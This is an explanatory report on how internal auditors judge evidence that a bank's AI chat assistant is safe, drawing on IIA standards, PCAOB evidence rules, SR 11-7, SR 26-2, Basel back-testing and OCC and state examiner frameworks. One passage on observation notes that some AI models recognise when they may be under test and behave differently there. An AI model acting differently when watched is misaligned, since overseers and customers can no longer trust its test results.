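# What counts as sufficient evidence of AI safety for an internal auditor

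## What an internal auditor concludes and what the evidence must show

Internal audit gives an organisation's board an independent view of whether risk management and controls work. A control is any action people take to manage a risk, such as a spending limit, a second signature or a filter on a computer system's outputs. Internal auditors have long examined payroll, lending and cybersecurity, and they now also examine large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions have AI assessments in their audit plans.

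The auditor usually starts from a claim that somebody else has made. Suppose a bank uses a language model in its website chat to answer questions about accounts and fees. The managers responsible for it report to the board that the assistant is safe enough to answer customers without staff reading each reply. They have test results, a report from a team that tried to make the assistant misbehave, and some months of trial records. The auditor must decide whether this evidence justifies the claim, which is a narrower question than whether the assistant is safe. If nobody had tested the assistant, it might still be harmless, but the auditor would have to report that the bank had no grounds for saying so.

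### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body whose *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) guide internal auditing worldwide. It describes the work around a risk as divided into three lines. An older IIA practice guide, *Auditing Model Risk Management*, applied this scheme to the mathematical models that banks use in business decisions. That guide relies on SR 11-7, US supervisory guidance from 2011 that regulators rescinded in April 2026, so its regulatory references are out of date. The scheme is still in use, and the IIA has since applied it to AI.

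The people who build, own and use a model form the first line. For the chat assistant, that is the product team. Risk management and compliance form the second line, which includes model validation, the independent testing of a model by people who did not build it. Internal audit is the third line, which is separate from the other two and reports to the board.

Under the practice guide, internal auditors review whether the framework of policies, procedures and controls is adequate and give an opinion on the whole process. They do not carry out or repeat the validators' work, but they need to understand the methods well enough to assess a model's design and operation. As an exception, when independent validation is impractical and an organisation's developers have to test their own model, the guide calls for an independent party, such as internal audit, to review the results.

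ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, takes the same view of AI. Its *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026) points out that the IIA's Standards require internal audit to assess whether the organisation identifies, manages and reports its significant risks, but not to validate AI models technically. ICAEW adds that most AI risk lies in governance and human oversight, and little in the code. It offers no data for this claim, which seems doubtful for language models. A bank's model can give a fluent but wrong answer about an overdraft fee even if the bank has clearly documented who is accountable for the model. An auditor who looked only at governance would also be unable to tell if the validators had tested the wrong thing.

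### Whose conclusion is it?

Several professionals may read the same file on the chat assistant and properly reach different conclusions, because each has a different question to answer.

A validator judges whether the model does what the bank wants it for, and within what limits. The result might be an approval, a refusal, or permission to use the assistant for questions about fees but not about mortgages.

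An external auditor gives an opinion on the financial statements, so AI matters to that opinion only as far as it can affect the figures. The American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid on AI in October 2026. It advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). If a bank's chat assistant misinformed thousands of customers, the external auditor might have little concern as long as the refunds were small relative to the bank's accounts.

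A regulator checks whether the bank meets its legal and supervisory obligations, and can compel changes if it does not. If the regulator raises no objection, that does not mean it has judged the bank's assistant to be safe.

The internal auditor reaches a conclusion about the process that produced the safety claim. Under Standard 14.5 of the IIA's Standards, the conclusion of an assurance engagement must include a judgement on whether governance, risk management or control processes are effective, and must acknowledge those that are. To reach that judgement, the auditor compares the criteria (what should exist) with the condition (what does exist), and any gap between them is a finding. For the assistant, the auditor might conclude that the bank's testing and monitoring are effective, except that nobody repeated the tests after the supplier changed the model in June. Some audit departments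 add a rating, for instance on a scale from satisfactory to unsatisfactory.

Internal auditors have a good reason to leave the testing to others. If they validated models, nobody inside the bank would be left to check validation independently. But an auditor who never uses the assistant depends entirely on other people's accounts of it. A limited form of retesting reduces that dependence. External auditors call it reperformance, and it means independently repeating a procedure that the company's staff carried out. For example, an internal auditor could rerun fifty of the validators' test conversations, which may take an afternoon with a chat assistant. This would show whether the validators reported accurately what happened, though it would not validate the assistant.

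### Safe from what?

AI safety covers harms that have little in common. The bank's everyday worry is that the assistant will give a wrong answer, such as telling a customer that a transfer is free when the bank charges for it. The assistant might also reveal one customer's details to another, or serve people worse when their English is poor. If the bank also lets the model take actions, such as moving money, an error can result in a wrong transaction. Fraudsters may try to persuade the model to break its rules. The most extreme harm is catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a very capable model to help build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. That danger mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

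Evidence about one of these harms seldom applies to another. Wrong answers about fees arise in ordinary use, so a fair sample of ordinary conversations can show how common they are. The bank may decide to tolerate a few and refund the customers. Someone who wants help with a weapon will rephrase the request and keep trying, and one success may be too many. Even a million ordinary conversations would provide almost no evidence about that risk.

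Conversely, a developer may show convincingly that its model refuses to help with weapons, but that doesn't tell the bank whether the model can read a fee schedule. A bank that files the developer's results under "safety testing" still needs evidence for its own claim about the model.

### Relevant, reliable and sufficient

Standard 14.1 of the IIA's Standards requires internal auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient, and the IIA defines each term.

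Information is relevant when it fits the engagement's objectives, falls within its scope and contributes to its results. If the engagement concerns advice to customers, the developer's weapons tests are not relevant, however good they are.

Reliable information is factual and current. It is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, when other information corroborates it, and when it comes from a system with effective governance and controls. Suppliers update language models, so evidence about them can go out of date. An accurate test report from March may describe a version that the bank stopped using in June.

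Information is sufficient when it allows the auditor to complete the evaluation and would enable "a prudent, informed, and competent person" to repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. The auditor's own confidence is therefore not enough. A language model may give different answers to the same question, but the definition requires only the same conclusions, not identical outputs. A second auditor needs the questions, the model's version and settings, and the rule for marking answers. The number of trials must also be large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to reverse the verdict.

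If the evidence does not exist or the supplier will not release it, the auditor must decide whether to report its absence as a finding in its own right. A bank cannot get a clean opinion by explaining that nobody could obtain the evidence.

External auditors follow a similar rule. *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence for companies listed in the United States, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The standard does not bind internal auditors, but it is more explicit than the IIA's about how quantity and quality trade off. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less corroboration as the quality improves, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if the answer key for the assistant's test contains an out-of-date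 fee, marking more questions against that key will repeat the mistake.

The PCAOB also ranks sources. The comparisons below follow its ranking, with the bank's assistant as the illustration.

| More reliable | Less reliable | For the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source independent of the company | Internal sources only | An outside laboratory's test, against the product team's own |
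| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence obtained indirectly | Conversations the auditor reruns, against a slide that summarises them |
| Original documents | Copies and converted files | The raw conversation records, against a spreadsheet someone made from them |
| Company information under effective controls | Company information under weak controls | Records that developers cannot edit, against records that they can |

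The ranking holds only in general, and some evidence about AI doesn't fit it well. An outside laboratory may be independent of the bank but know nothing about the bank's fees. The model's supplier is also outside the bank, but it has a product to sell, so its published account of its own tests is hardly independent evidence that the product is safe. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* says that auditors must evaluate outside information before using it as evidence, even if the company has already relied on it. *AS 1105* adds that if a third party supplies evidence with restrictions or disclaimers, the auditor should consider how much they weaken it. Suppliers' documents about AI models often carry such disclaimers.

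Two other cautions in the same standard apply well to AI. The first is that observing a process provides evidence only about the moment of observation, and people may behave differently when watched. The PCAOB's example is staff counting stock. Some AI models can also recognise that they may be in a test, and when they do, their behaviour there is a weaker guide to their behaviour with customers. The second is that asking a company's staff is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works. If a product manager says the team attacks the assistant every month, the auditor can follow that up, but the evidence would be the monthly reports and signs that someone fixed the problems they described.

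Audit evidence also includes anything that contradicts management's claims. If the assistant scores well in testing while complaints about wrong fees are rising, the auditor has to find out why the two conflict, rather than accept the test scores by default.

### The material in the file

Evidence about a language model mostly comes in a few forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule; the bank might write five hundred questions about its fees and count the correct answers. A red-team report records testers' attempts to make the system misbehave, for example by posing as a customer and persuading it to reveal someone else's balance. A monitoring log records what the system did in use and any alerts it set off. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by these kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety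 cases come from industries with severe hazards, and frontier developers have begun to adapt them.

### Design and operation of a control

The auditor's opinion depends heavily on controls, and none of this material is itself a control. Auditors examine whether a control would manage the risk if it worked as intended (its design) and whether it works that way in practice (its operation).

Suppose the bank adds a program to check the chat assistant's replies. Whenever a reply contains a price, the program compares it with the official fee schedule and holds back any mismatch until a member of staff has looked at it. The program would miss a reply that wrongly promises a service "at no charge", because that reply contains no price. This is a design flaw, and records showing that the program always ran as designed would not reveal it. A well-designed control could also fail in use, for example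 if the program was switched off for two weeks in August or staff released the held replies in batches without reading them.

The IIA's Standards suggest that auditors may assess the design of controls while planning the engagement, because this shows which controls to test for effectiveness. A control that could not work as designed is hardly worth testing in operation. After assessing both design and effectiveness, the auditor estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. Before launch, the auditor can examine only the design and some rehearsals, so an opinion at that stage should state that it cannot cover how the controls operate with real customers.

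Many organisations seem to get no further than designing controls, if they get that far. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. ICAEW says an AI policy is a starting point, not a control. This distinction is useful to an auditor who has been given extensive documentation, because a rule that staff must check the assistant's replies has no effect unless staff follow it.

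### How sure the auditor has to be

An auditor can give different levels of assurance. The glossary of the IIA's Standards mentions limited and reasonable assurance and ties the choice to the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's procedures, but defines neither term. *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the Portuguese edition of the IIA's AI Auditing Framework, explains reasonable assurance, the higher level, as a high probability, short of certainty, that controls mitigate the risks. It applies the same logic to assurance over AI.

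Limited assurance rests on less work than reasonable assurance. By convention in external assurance, the auditor words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. For the chat assistant, interviews and a reading of the validation report might support such a conclusion. Reasonable assurance would require more, such as rerunning some of the tests and tracing a sample of alerts from the log to the person who dealt with them.

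"Reasonable assurance" describes how much confidence the auditor's work supports. A board can easily misread it as a promise that the assistant is seldom wrong, but an auditor could be very sure that the assistant gets one fee question in twenty wrong.

### What the Institute has issued on AI

The IIA updated its AI Auditing Framework in September 2024, adding material on generative AI. It covers governance, management and internal audit, and ends with a checklist that the IIA (2024) describes as a quick-start guide for organisations to adapt. Auditors should find out, among other things, what data goes into a system, who has access to it, and how the organisation tests it before and after launch.

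The framework's most practical advice on evidence concerns suppliers. If a supplier will not provide details of the data behind its model, the IIA advises the organisation to document the gap and disclose it as a potential risk. The auditors should then keep the board informed of the consequences, such as a run of biased outputs that suggests a problem in the undisclosed data. The organisation may eventually change supplier. This advice is consistent with Standard 14.1, under which missing evidence can itself be a finding.

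The checklist is weaker on how much evidence is enough. One item requires auditors to verify that testing ensures the AI meets its objectives and is free of bias. But a test can show only that bias, measured in a particular way, stayed below a particular level in the cases tried. The checklist doesn't specify a level or a number of tests.

The framework is also not compulsory. The IIA's mandatory rules are the Standards and a small set of Topical Requirements, which set a minimum for audits of particular risks. *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard* (Seeuws and Powers, 2025), by two IIA staff members, explains that AI was left out because there was not yet agreement on how organisations should govern and control it, so guidance was more suitable. The 2026 requirements cover cybersecurity, third parties, organisational behaviour and organisational resilience, according to KPMG's *IIA Topical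 Requirements for Internal Auditing* (2026). The first two will often apply to a bank's chat assistant because it runs on a supplier's model and is public-facing.

The 2026 additions on AI itself have been practical aids. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced questionnaires for management, risk managers, audit committees and boards to accompany the framework. *The IPPF*, the IIA's catalogue of standards and guidance, also lists a tool for auditing AI in banking organisations. The auditor has to look to the organisation's own risk tolerance for a threshold and, in a bank, also to what its supervisors have asked for.

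## What bank supervisors ask for as proof that a model works

Long before language models existed, banks used mathematical models to estimate things like whether borrowers will repay and how much the bank could lose on its trades in a day. If such a model is wrong, the bank can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, have therefore set out in some detail how a bank should show that its models work. An internal auditor who needs a standard of proof for an AI system can start with that guidance.

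SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated how badly their investments could fall at the same time, and too few people were in a position to challenge those models.

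The three agencies rescinded SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, SR 26-2, does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text, or agentic AI, which takes actions to complete tasks. SR 11-7 is still a useful template because it describes the evidence for a model in much more detail than SR 26-2.

### What SR 11-7 treated as a model

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agency's copy of the 2011 text, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, such as an expert's opinion, but the output had to be quantitative.

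On a strict reading of SR 11-7, a chat assistant that wrote sentences about overdraft fees was not a model. The same language model would probably have been one if the bank had used it to score loan applications. In a footnote, the agencies told banks to apply a rigorous control process to qualitative approaches outside the definition of a model.

In the 2011 text, the agencies defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. They distinguished errors in a model from misuse of a sound one. For example, a bank might test its assistant thoroughly on fees and then let customers ask it about mortgages. The test results would still be accurate, but they wouldn't be evidence that the assistant handles mortgage questions well.

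### The evidence for a working model

Under SR 11-7, validation had three core elements: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Validators judged conceptual soundness by examining whether the model's design made sense and whether its developers could justify their choices. They read the documentation, compared the method with alternatives and checked that the data represented the bank's own customers. They also ran sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly to see how the output changes. For example, raising a loan applicant's income by 1% should slightly lower the estimated risk of default, and if the estimate jumps instead, the model may be unstable. Validators were also expected to try extreme values to find where the model stopped being reliable.

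Ongoing monitoring began when the bank put the model to use. Staff had to confirm that the input data was still accurate, that nobody could alter the code without approval and that the system logged every change. They also did what the agencies called benchmarking, which meant comparing the model's results with those of another model or data source, not scoring it on a set of test questions. If two credit models agreed, the agencies counted that in the model's favour but warned banks not to rely on it too much, since two models built on the same mistaken assumption will also agree.

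The 2011 text is particularly good on overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. The agencies treated each override as a sign of a limitation in the model, and asked banks to record the reasons and check whether the staff had been right. If overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed rebuilding. This approach works well for a language model that drafts replies for staff to approve. If employees rewrite 30% of the drafts about foreign transfers and 2% of the rest, the bank learns that the model is weak on foreign transfers without having to run a test.

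Outcomes analysis compared the model's outputs with what actually happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default, the bank waited and counted the defaults. Its main form was back-testing, which covers a period not used to build the model. The agencies insisted that good results on holdout data, which the developers had set aside while building the model, could not replace back-testing. An auditor can apply the same distinction to the chat assistant. Five hundred test questions that the product team wrote before launch are more like holdout data, even if the model has never seen them. Checking a sample of replies that real customers received is closer to outcomes analysis.

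SR 11-7 set no pass mark itself. It told banks to set their own thresholds for acceptable error in advance, and to adjust or redevelop a model whose results consistently fell outside them. It also warned banks that "Any single test is rarely sufficient", because a statistical test often cannot settle whether a hypothesis is true from the sample available, and because each test misses some problems. For example, a lending model that ranked every borrower correctly from safest to riskiest would get a perfect score on a test of ranking, even if it underestimated all of their default rates by half.

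When a bank could not validate a model before using it, usually because it had too little data, the agencies expected it to document this, tell users and senior management, and compensate with other controls. If validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was to bar its use or allow it only under very tight constraints. Banks also had to review each model at least once a year.

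### Effective challenge

All of this evidence comes from people inside the bank, many of whom want the model to pass. To address this, SR 11-7 called for effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. According to the FDIC text, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the assistant has the wrong incentives, and one who has never worked with language models lacks the competence. A validator with neither problem may still lack the influence to get limitations fixed if the head of retail banking can ignore the report.

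The agencies said that banks should judge validators' independence by actions and outcomes, and that separate reporting lines only supported it. They said a bank could demonstrate validation's influence by showing a pattern of instances in which it changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. An auditor can ask for a list of these changes. If the validation team has approved forty models in a row without conditions, the auditor should ask why. The developers may be excellent, but it is at least as likely that the validators have no real power to object.

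In the 2011 text, the agencies put less trust in challenge from the business staff who use a model. These staff know the work and can spot odd results, but the agencies observed that users seldom question an error that benefits them. A product team would probably notice quickly if the assistant promised refunds that customers were not due, but it might take much longer to notice the assistant discouraging customers from claiming refunds they were owed, because that error would reduce the team's costs.

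### What internal audit had to do

SR 11-7 gave internal audit the job of evaluating whether model risk management was comprehensive, rigorous and effective. It was more specific than the professional standards about how to do this. Internal auditors were to:

- verify that model owners and control staff followed the bank's policies;
- check that the inventory of models was accurate and complete;
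- test whether validations took place on time, and whether the bank had added controls where validation was weak;
- evaluate how the bank set and monitored limits on the use of each model;
- test whether staff followed the procedures for updating models;
- assess the objectivity, competence and standing of the validators.

Findings went to the board or its delegate. Any auditor who had helped with validation could not take part in assessing the overall framework.

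Much of this requires no knowledge of how a model works, and it applies easily to language models. The inventory check may be the most productive of the six. An auditor can pick ten systems from the inventory and look for their validation reports, but should also find ten AI tools that staff use and check whether the inventory includes them, because starting from the inventory can't uncover tools that nobody registered.

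Assessing the validators is harder. The agencies wanted auditors to find out whether validators had the right incentives to discover and report problems. That requires interviews, a review of pay and promotion, and enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak validation report.

### A standard with numbers: the Basel test

Banking does have a pass mark in one area, models of market risk (the risk of losing money when prices move). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together supervisors from many countries, introduced a test for these models in 1996. The FDIC text cites this type of test as a well-known example of back-testing.

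Each day the bank's model estimates value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the loss the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank then compares the estimate with the day's actual result, and a day with a larger loss counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct model should average 2.5 exceptions.

Chance alone will produce more in some years and fewer in others, so the Committee did not draw a single line at two or three. It created three zones. From 0 to 4 exceptions is green, from 5 to 9 is yellow, and 10 or more is red. If exceptions occur independently and each day has probability *p* of producing one, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

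P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model *p* is 0.01. The table shows how often three models would land in each zone, one of them correct and two that underestimate the risk.

| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days, as the model claims | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
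| 2% of days | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% of days | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A correct model almost never reaches the red zone, so supervisors can treat a red result as strong evidence that the model is faulty. A green result is much weaker evidence that the model is correct, because a model with twice the claimed rate of exceptions would still be green in about 44% of years. The yellow zone covers results that could easily come from either a good model or a bad one. A bank in the yellow zone has to hold more capital as exceptions accumulate, and its supervisor looks for an explanation.

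An auditor can learn a lot from this design. The Committee defined failure so precisely that two people with the same records would count the same number of exceptions. It fixed the number of trials, the zones and the consequences before anyone saw the results. It also accepted that a year of data would leave many cases inconclusive, and decided what would happen in those cases.

The test has gaps, some of which SR 11-7 pointed out. It ignores when exceptions occur, so a bank could have four in one terrible week and remain in the green zone. That would suggest the model fails under stress, when the bank needs it most. The agencies therefore asked banks to check whether exceptions cluster and to compare losses with other points on the predicted distribution. The test also ignores the size of exceptions, so a loss slightly above the model's figure counts the same as one ten times as large.

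The chat assistant has no such standard. Market prices give the bank a profit or loss every evening, but somebody has to read the assistant's replies to find out which were wrong. The bank must also choose its own acceptable error rate, because no supervisor has published one.

### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas of the 2011 guidance. Validation still consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, and effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. The new text is much shorter and leaves more for each bank to decide.

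| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What is a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | A *complex* quantitative method that does so; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no theory behind them are excluded |
| The harm in question | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Validation before first use | Expected, unless it is not feasible | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify earlier use |
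| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Internal audit | Assesses the framework as a matter of course | Evaluates practices in cases where it is part of the bank's model risk management |
| Main audience | In the FDIC's version, banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

SR 26-2 also explains more clearly that materiality, or how much a model matters, depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is to the bank's decisions, which the bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is the nature and importance of the task, so a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks higher than one that does not. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it needs to do little more than list the model and watch for changes that would make it material.

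This makes sense for a bank with hundreds of models and a small validation team. It also gives the auditor ratings to check, because a low rating now exempts a model from most of the work. If the product team chooses the rating, it effectively decides how closely others will examine its own model. Portfolio size would also be a poor measure for a chat assistant, which has no portfolio but may serve a million customers.

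The rule on early use is a smaller change than it looks, because SR 11-7 also let control staff grant temporary exceptions from normal validation. Under SR 26-2, a bank that uses a model before validation is complete should pay closer attention to its limitations, tell the people concerned and decide on controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. An auditor can test each of these, for instance by checking that users were sent a dated message before the launch.

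The change to internal audit's role could matter more. In 2011 the agencies assumed that internal audit would assess model risk management. The 2026 text describes what internal audit generally does "in cases where" a bank has included it. A bank might conclude that it can leave internal audit out, but it would then have to explain to its board who else is checking the second line, and the internal auditors' professional standards would still require them to consider the bank's significant risks.

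The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. According to a footnote, however, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. American Banker's article argues that the label "guidance" may matter less than it seems to. It reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule in the legal sense, although the agencies had issued it as guidance.

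For an internal auditor, failure to follow SR 26-2 is now a weak criterion for a finding. The bank's own policy is a stronger one if it requires validation before launch and the bank launched the assistant without it. If the bank has deleted its validation policy since April, the issue is harder to raise, and the auditor should probably take it to the board.

### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

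The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that predicts defaults. The footnote also says that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of suitable controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. A bank therefore cannot reasonably read the exclusion as permission to run a language model without controls. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) likewise argues that banks are still obliged to face the risks.

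The 2011 footnote said something similar about qualitative approaches. In both cases the agencies wanted controls on systems outside the definition but did not describe those controls. The excluded systems were a fairly minor group of methods in 2011, but in 2026 they include the AI systems that banks are most eager to adopt.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request is a public call for comments. It can lead to guidance later, but it sets no standard, so an auditor could not test a chat assistant against it. The exclusion was still in place in November, when the OCC repeated it in a document for its own examiners.

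### The OCC examiner framework

That document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order of autumn 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, including their expected future capabilities. The term does not imply that a machine surpasses human beings, so it covers a bank's chat assistant. The OCC also discloses that it used such a system to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

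The framework helps examiners evaluate AI in ordinary banking activities such as lending, payments and customer service. The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars, with some components appearing under two. The last column gives example questions for the chat assistant.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it discuss mortgages, or only fees? |
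| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a customer who acts on a wrong answer? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops it from revealing another customer's balance? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who sees the complaints, and who has to act on them? |
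| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the bank switch it off and still answer customers? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | How does the bank know that last spring's controls still work? |

Under the framework's main principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much decision-making it takes over and how much human oversight it has. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

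This is a useful correction to SR 26-2, whose definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no theory behind them. It also suggests that an auditor should look first at what a system is allowed to do. If the bank lets its assistant refund fees, the assistant belongs in a higher tier from that day, even if the language model behind it has not changed.

The assurance pillar is closest to the auditor's work. It is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to operate effectively, so a description of well-designed controls would not be enough. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may vary with materiality. The OCC puts internal audit in this pillar together with independent challenge, which suggests examiners may ask what internal audit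 has done about AI.

An auditor might also expect a bank to document, before deployment and after any material change, what a system is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a human must review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events is important because a monthly accuracy figure of 98% would be the same whether the other 2% of replies gave slightly outdated opening hours or told customers to send money to a fraudster.

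The framework also separates two forms of human oversight that people often confuse. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, someone watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An auditor should ask for evidence of that practical ability, because one employee watching two thousand conversations at once can't intervene effectively, even with the authority to do so.

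The OCC's framework uses the verb "may" throughout and creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. They also do not need a separate risk appetite for AI, because examiners are to treat AI as something that changes existing risks, such as operational or credit risk.

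An internal auditor should therefore not write that the bank "fails" the framework, but ignoring a public list of what examiners may consider would be odd. A bank can adopt parts of the framework as internal policy, and the auditor can then hold the bank to that policy as usual.

### The state examiners' guide

The OCC supervises only some US banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. The guide covers the generative AI systems that federal model-risk guidance leaves out, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

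The guide matters most to smaller banks, because SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at those with more than $30 billion in assets and most state-supervised banks are far below that. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November the states were making AI part of routine supervision for banks and other financial companies, including expectations for how these companies document their use of it. For a small bank with no validation department, a list of documents that examiners may request could be more useful than a set of principles. The auditor can use the list to see which records to look for, but a complete set of records does not prove that the assistant gives correct answers.

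### Rules outside the United States

Other authorities have generally been more willing to bring language models within their rules.

| Rule | Does it cover language models? | Evidence it asks for | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority | Yes, in effect: a model's output may be qualitative | Model inventory, independent validation, performance monitoring, internal audit's assessment | In force since May 2024 |
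| Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Yes: its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning | Inventory, risk rating, independent review, monitoring | Final text September 2025; takes effect May 2027 |
| Guidelines on AI risk management, from the Monetary Authority of Singapore | Yes: the draft names generative AI and AI agents | AI inventory, materiality assessment, testing, human oversight, monitoring | Draft published for consultation November 2025 |
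| The EU AI Act's duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system | Only in high-risk uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness | Human oversight, monitoring, system logs kept for at least six months | Originally due August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |

The UK authority's definition of a model in SS1/23 is close to SR 11-7's, except that it allows the output to be qualitative, which means it covers a system that writes sentences. SS1/23 is aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so many smaller British banks fall outside it.

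Unlike the others, the EU law regulates how a model is used, not the model itself. A bank that used a language model to help decide who gets a loan would face the duties on high-risk systems. The same bank's fee assistant would not, although customers would have to be told that they were talking to a machine. None of the four sets a maximum error rate for language models. An auditor in London or Toronto has firmer grounds than one in New York for insisting on independent validation, but no more guidance on whether 2% wrong answers is too many.

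### Do these principles work for systems that write and act?

Bankers and regulators disagree about whether principles designed for numerical estimates can be applied to language models at all. SR 26-2's exclusion suggests that the federal agencies doubted, at least, that the principles could be applied unchanged.

*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. There is a good case for this view, because little of SR 11-7 depends on the output being a number. SR 11-7 tells banks to state what a model is for, test it in the conditions in which they will use it, have independent people challenge it and keep checking it after launch. All of these steps also make sense for a system that writes English. The OCC takes a moderate version of this position. Under its framework, some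 principles of model risk management may be instructive for AI, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that change often and do not always give the same answer.

Some of the techniques also apply to the assistant. The overdraft fee is a matter of fact, so the bank can compare the assistant's quotes with the fee schedule and count the errors, much as it counts exceptions in the Basel test.

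SR 11-7 is hard to apply to language models because many of its 2011 techniques assume a different kind of model. American Banker's article, which is otherwise critical of the agencies, accepts that the guidance suited "deterministic statistical models" and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment.

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator reviews why the developers chose each variable. Nobody chose the variables in a language model. It learned billions of numerical settings from text, and its developers cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer. Sensitivity analysis requires a small change in the input, which is hard to define for text. A 1% rise in income is clearly small, but adding "not" to a customer's question can reverse its meaning. A validator can also test a model with extreme interest rates, but no list of extreme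 sentences could be complete.

Outcomes analysis has a different problem. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but often nothing that happens later shows whether a piece of advice was good. Somebody has to judge the advice, and two careful people may disagree.

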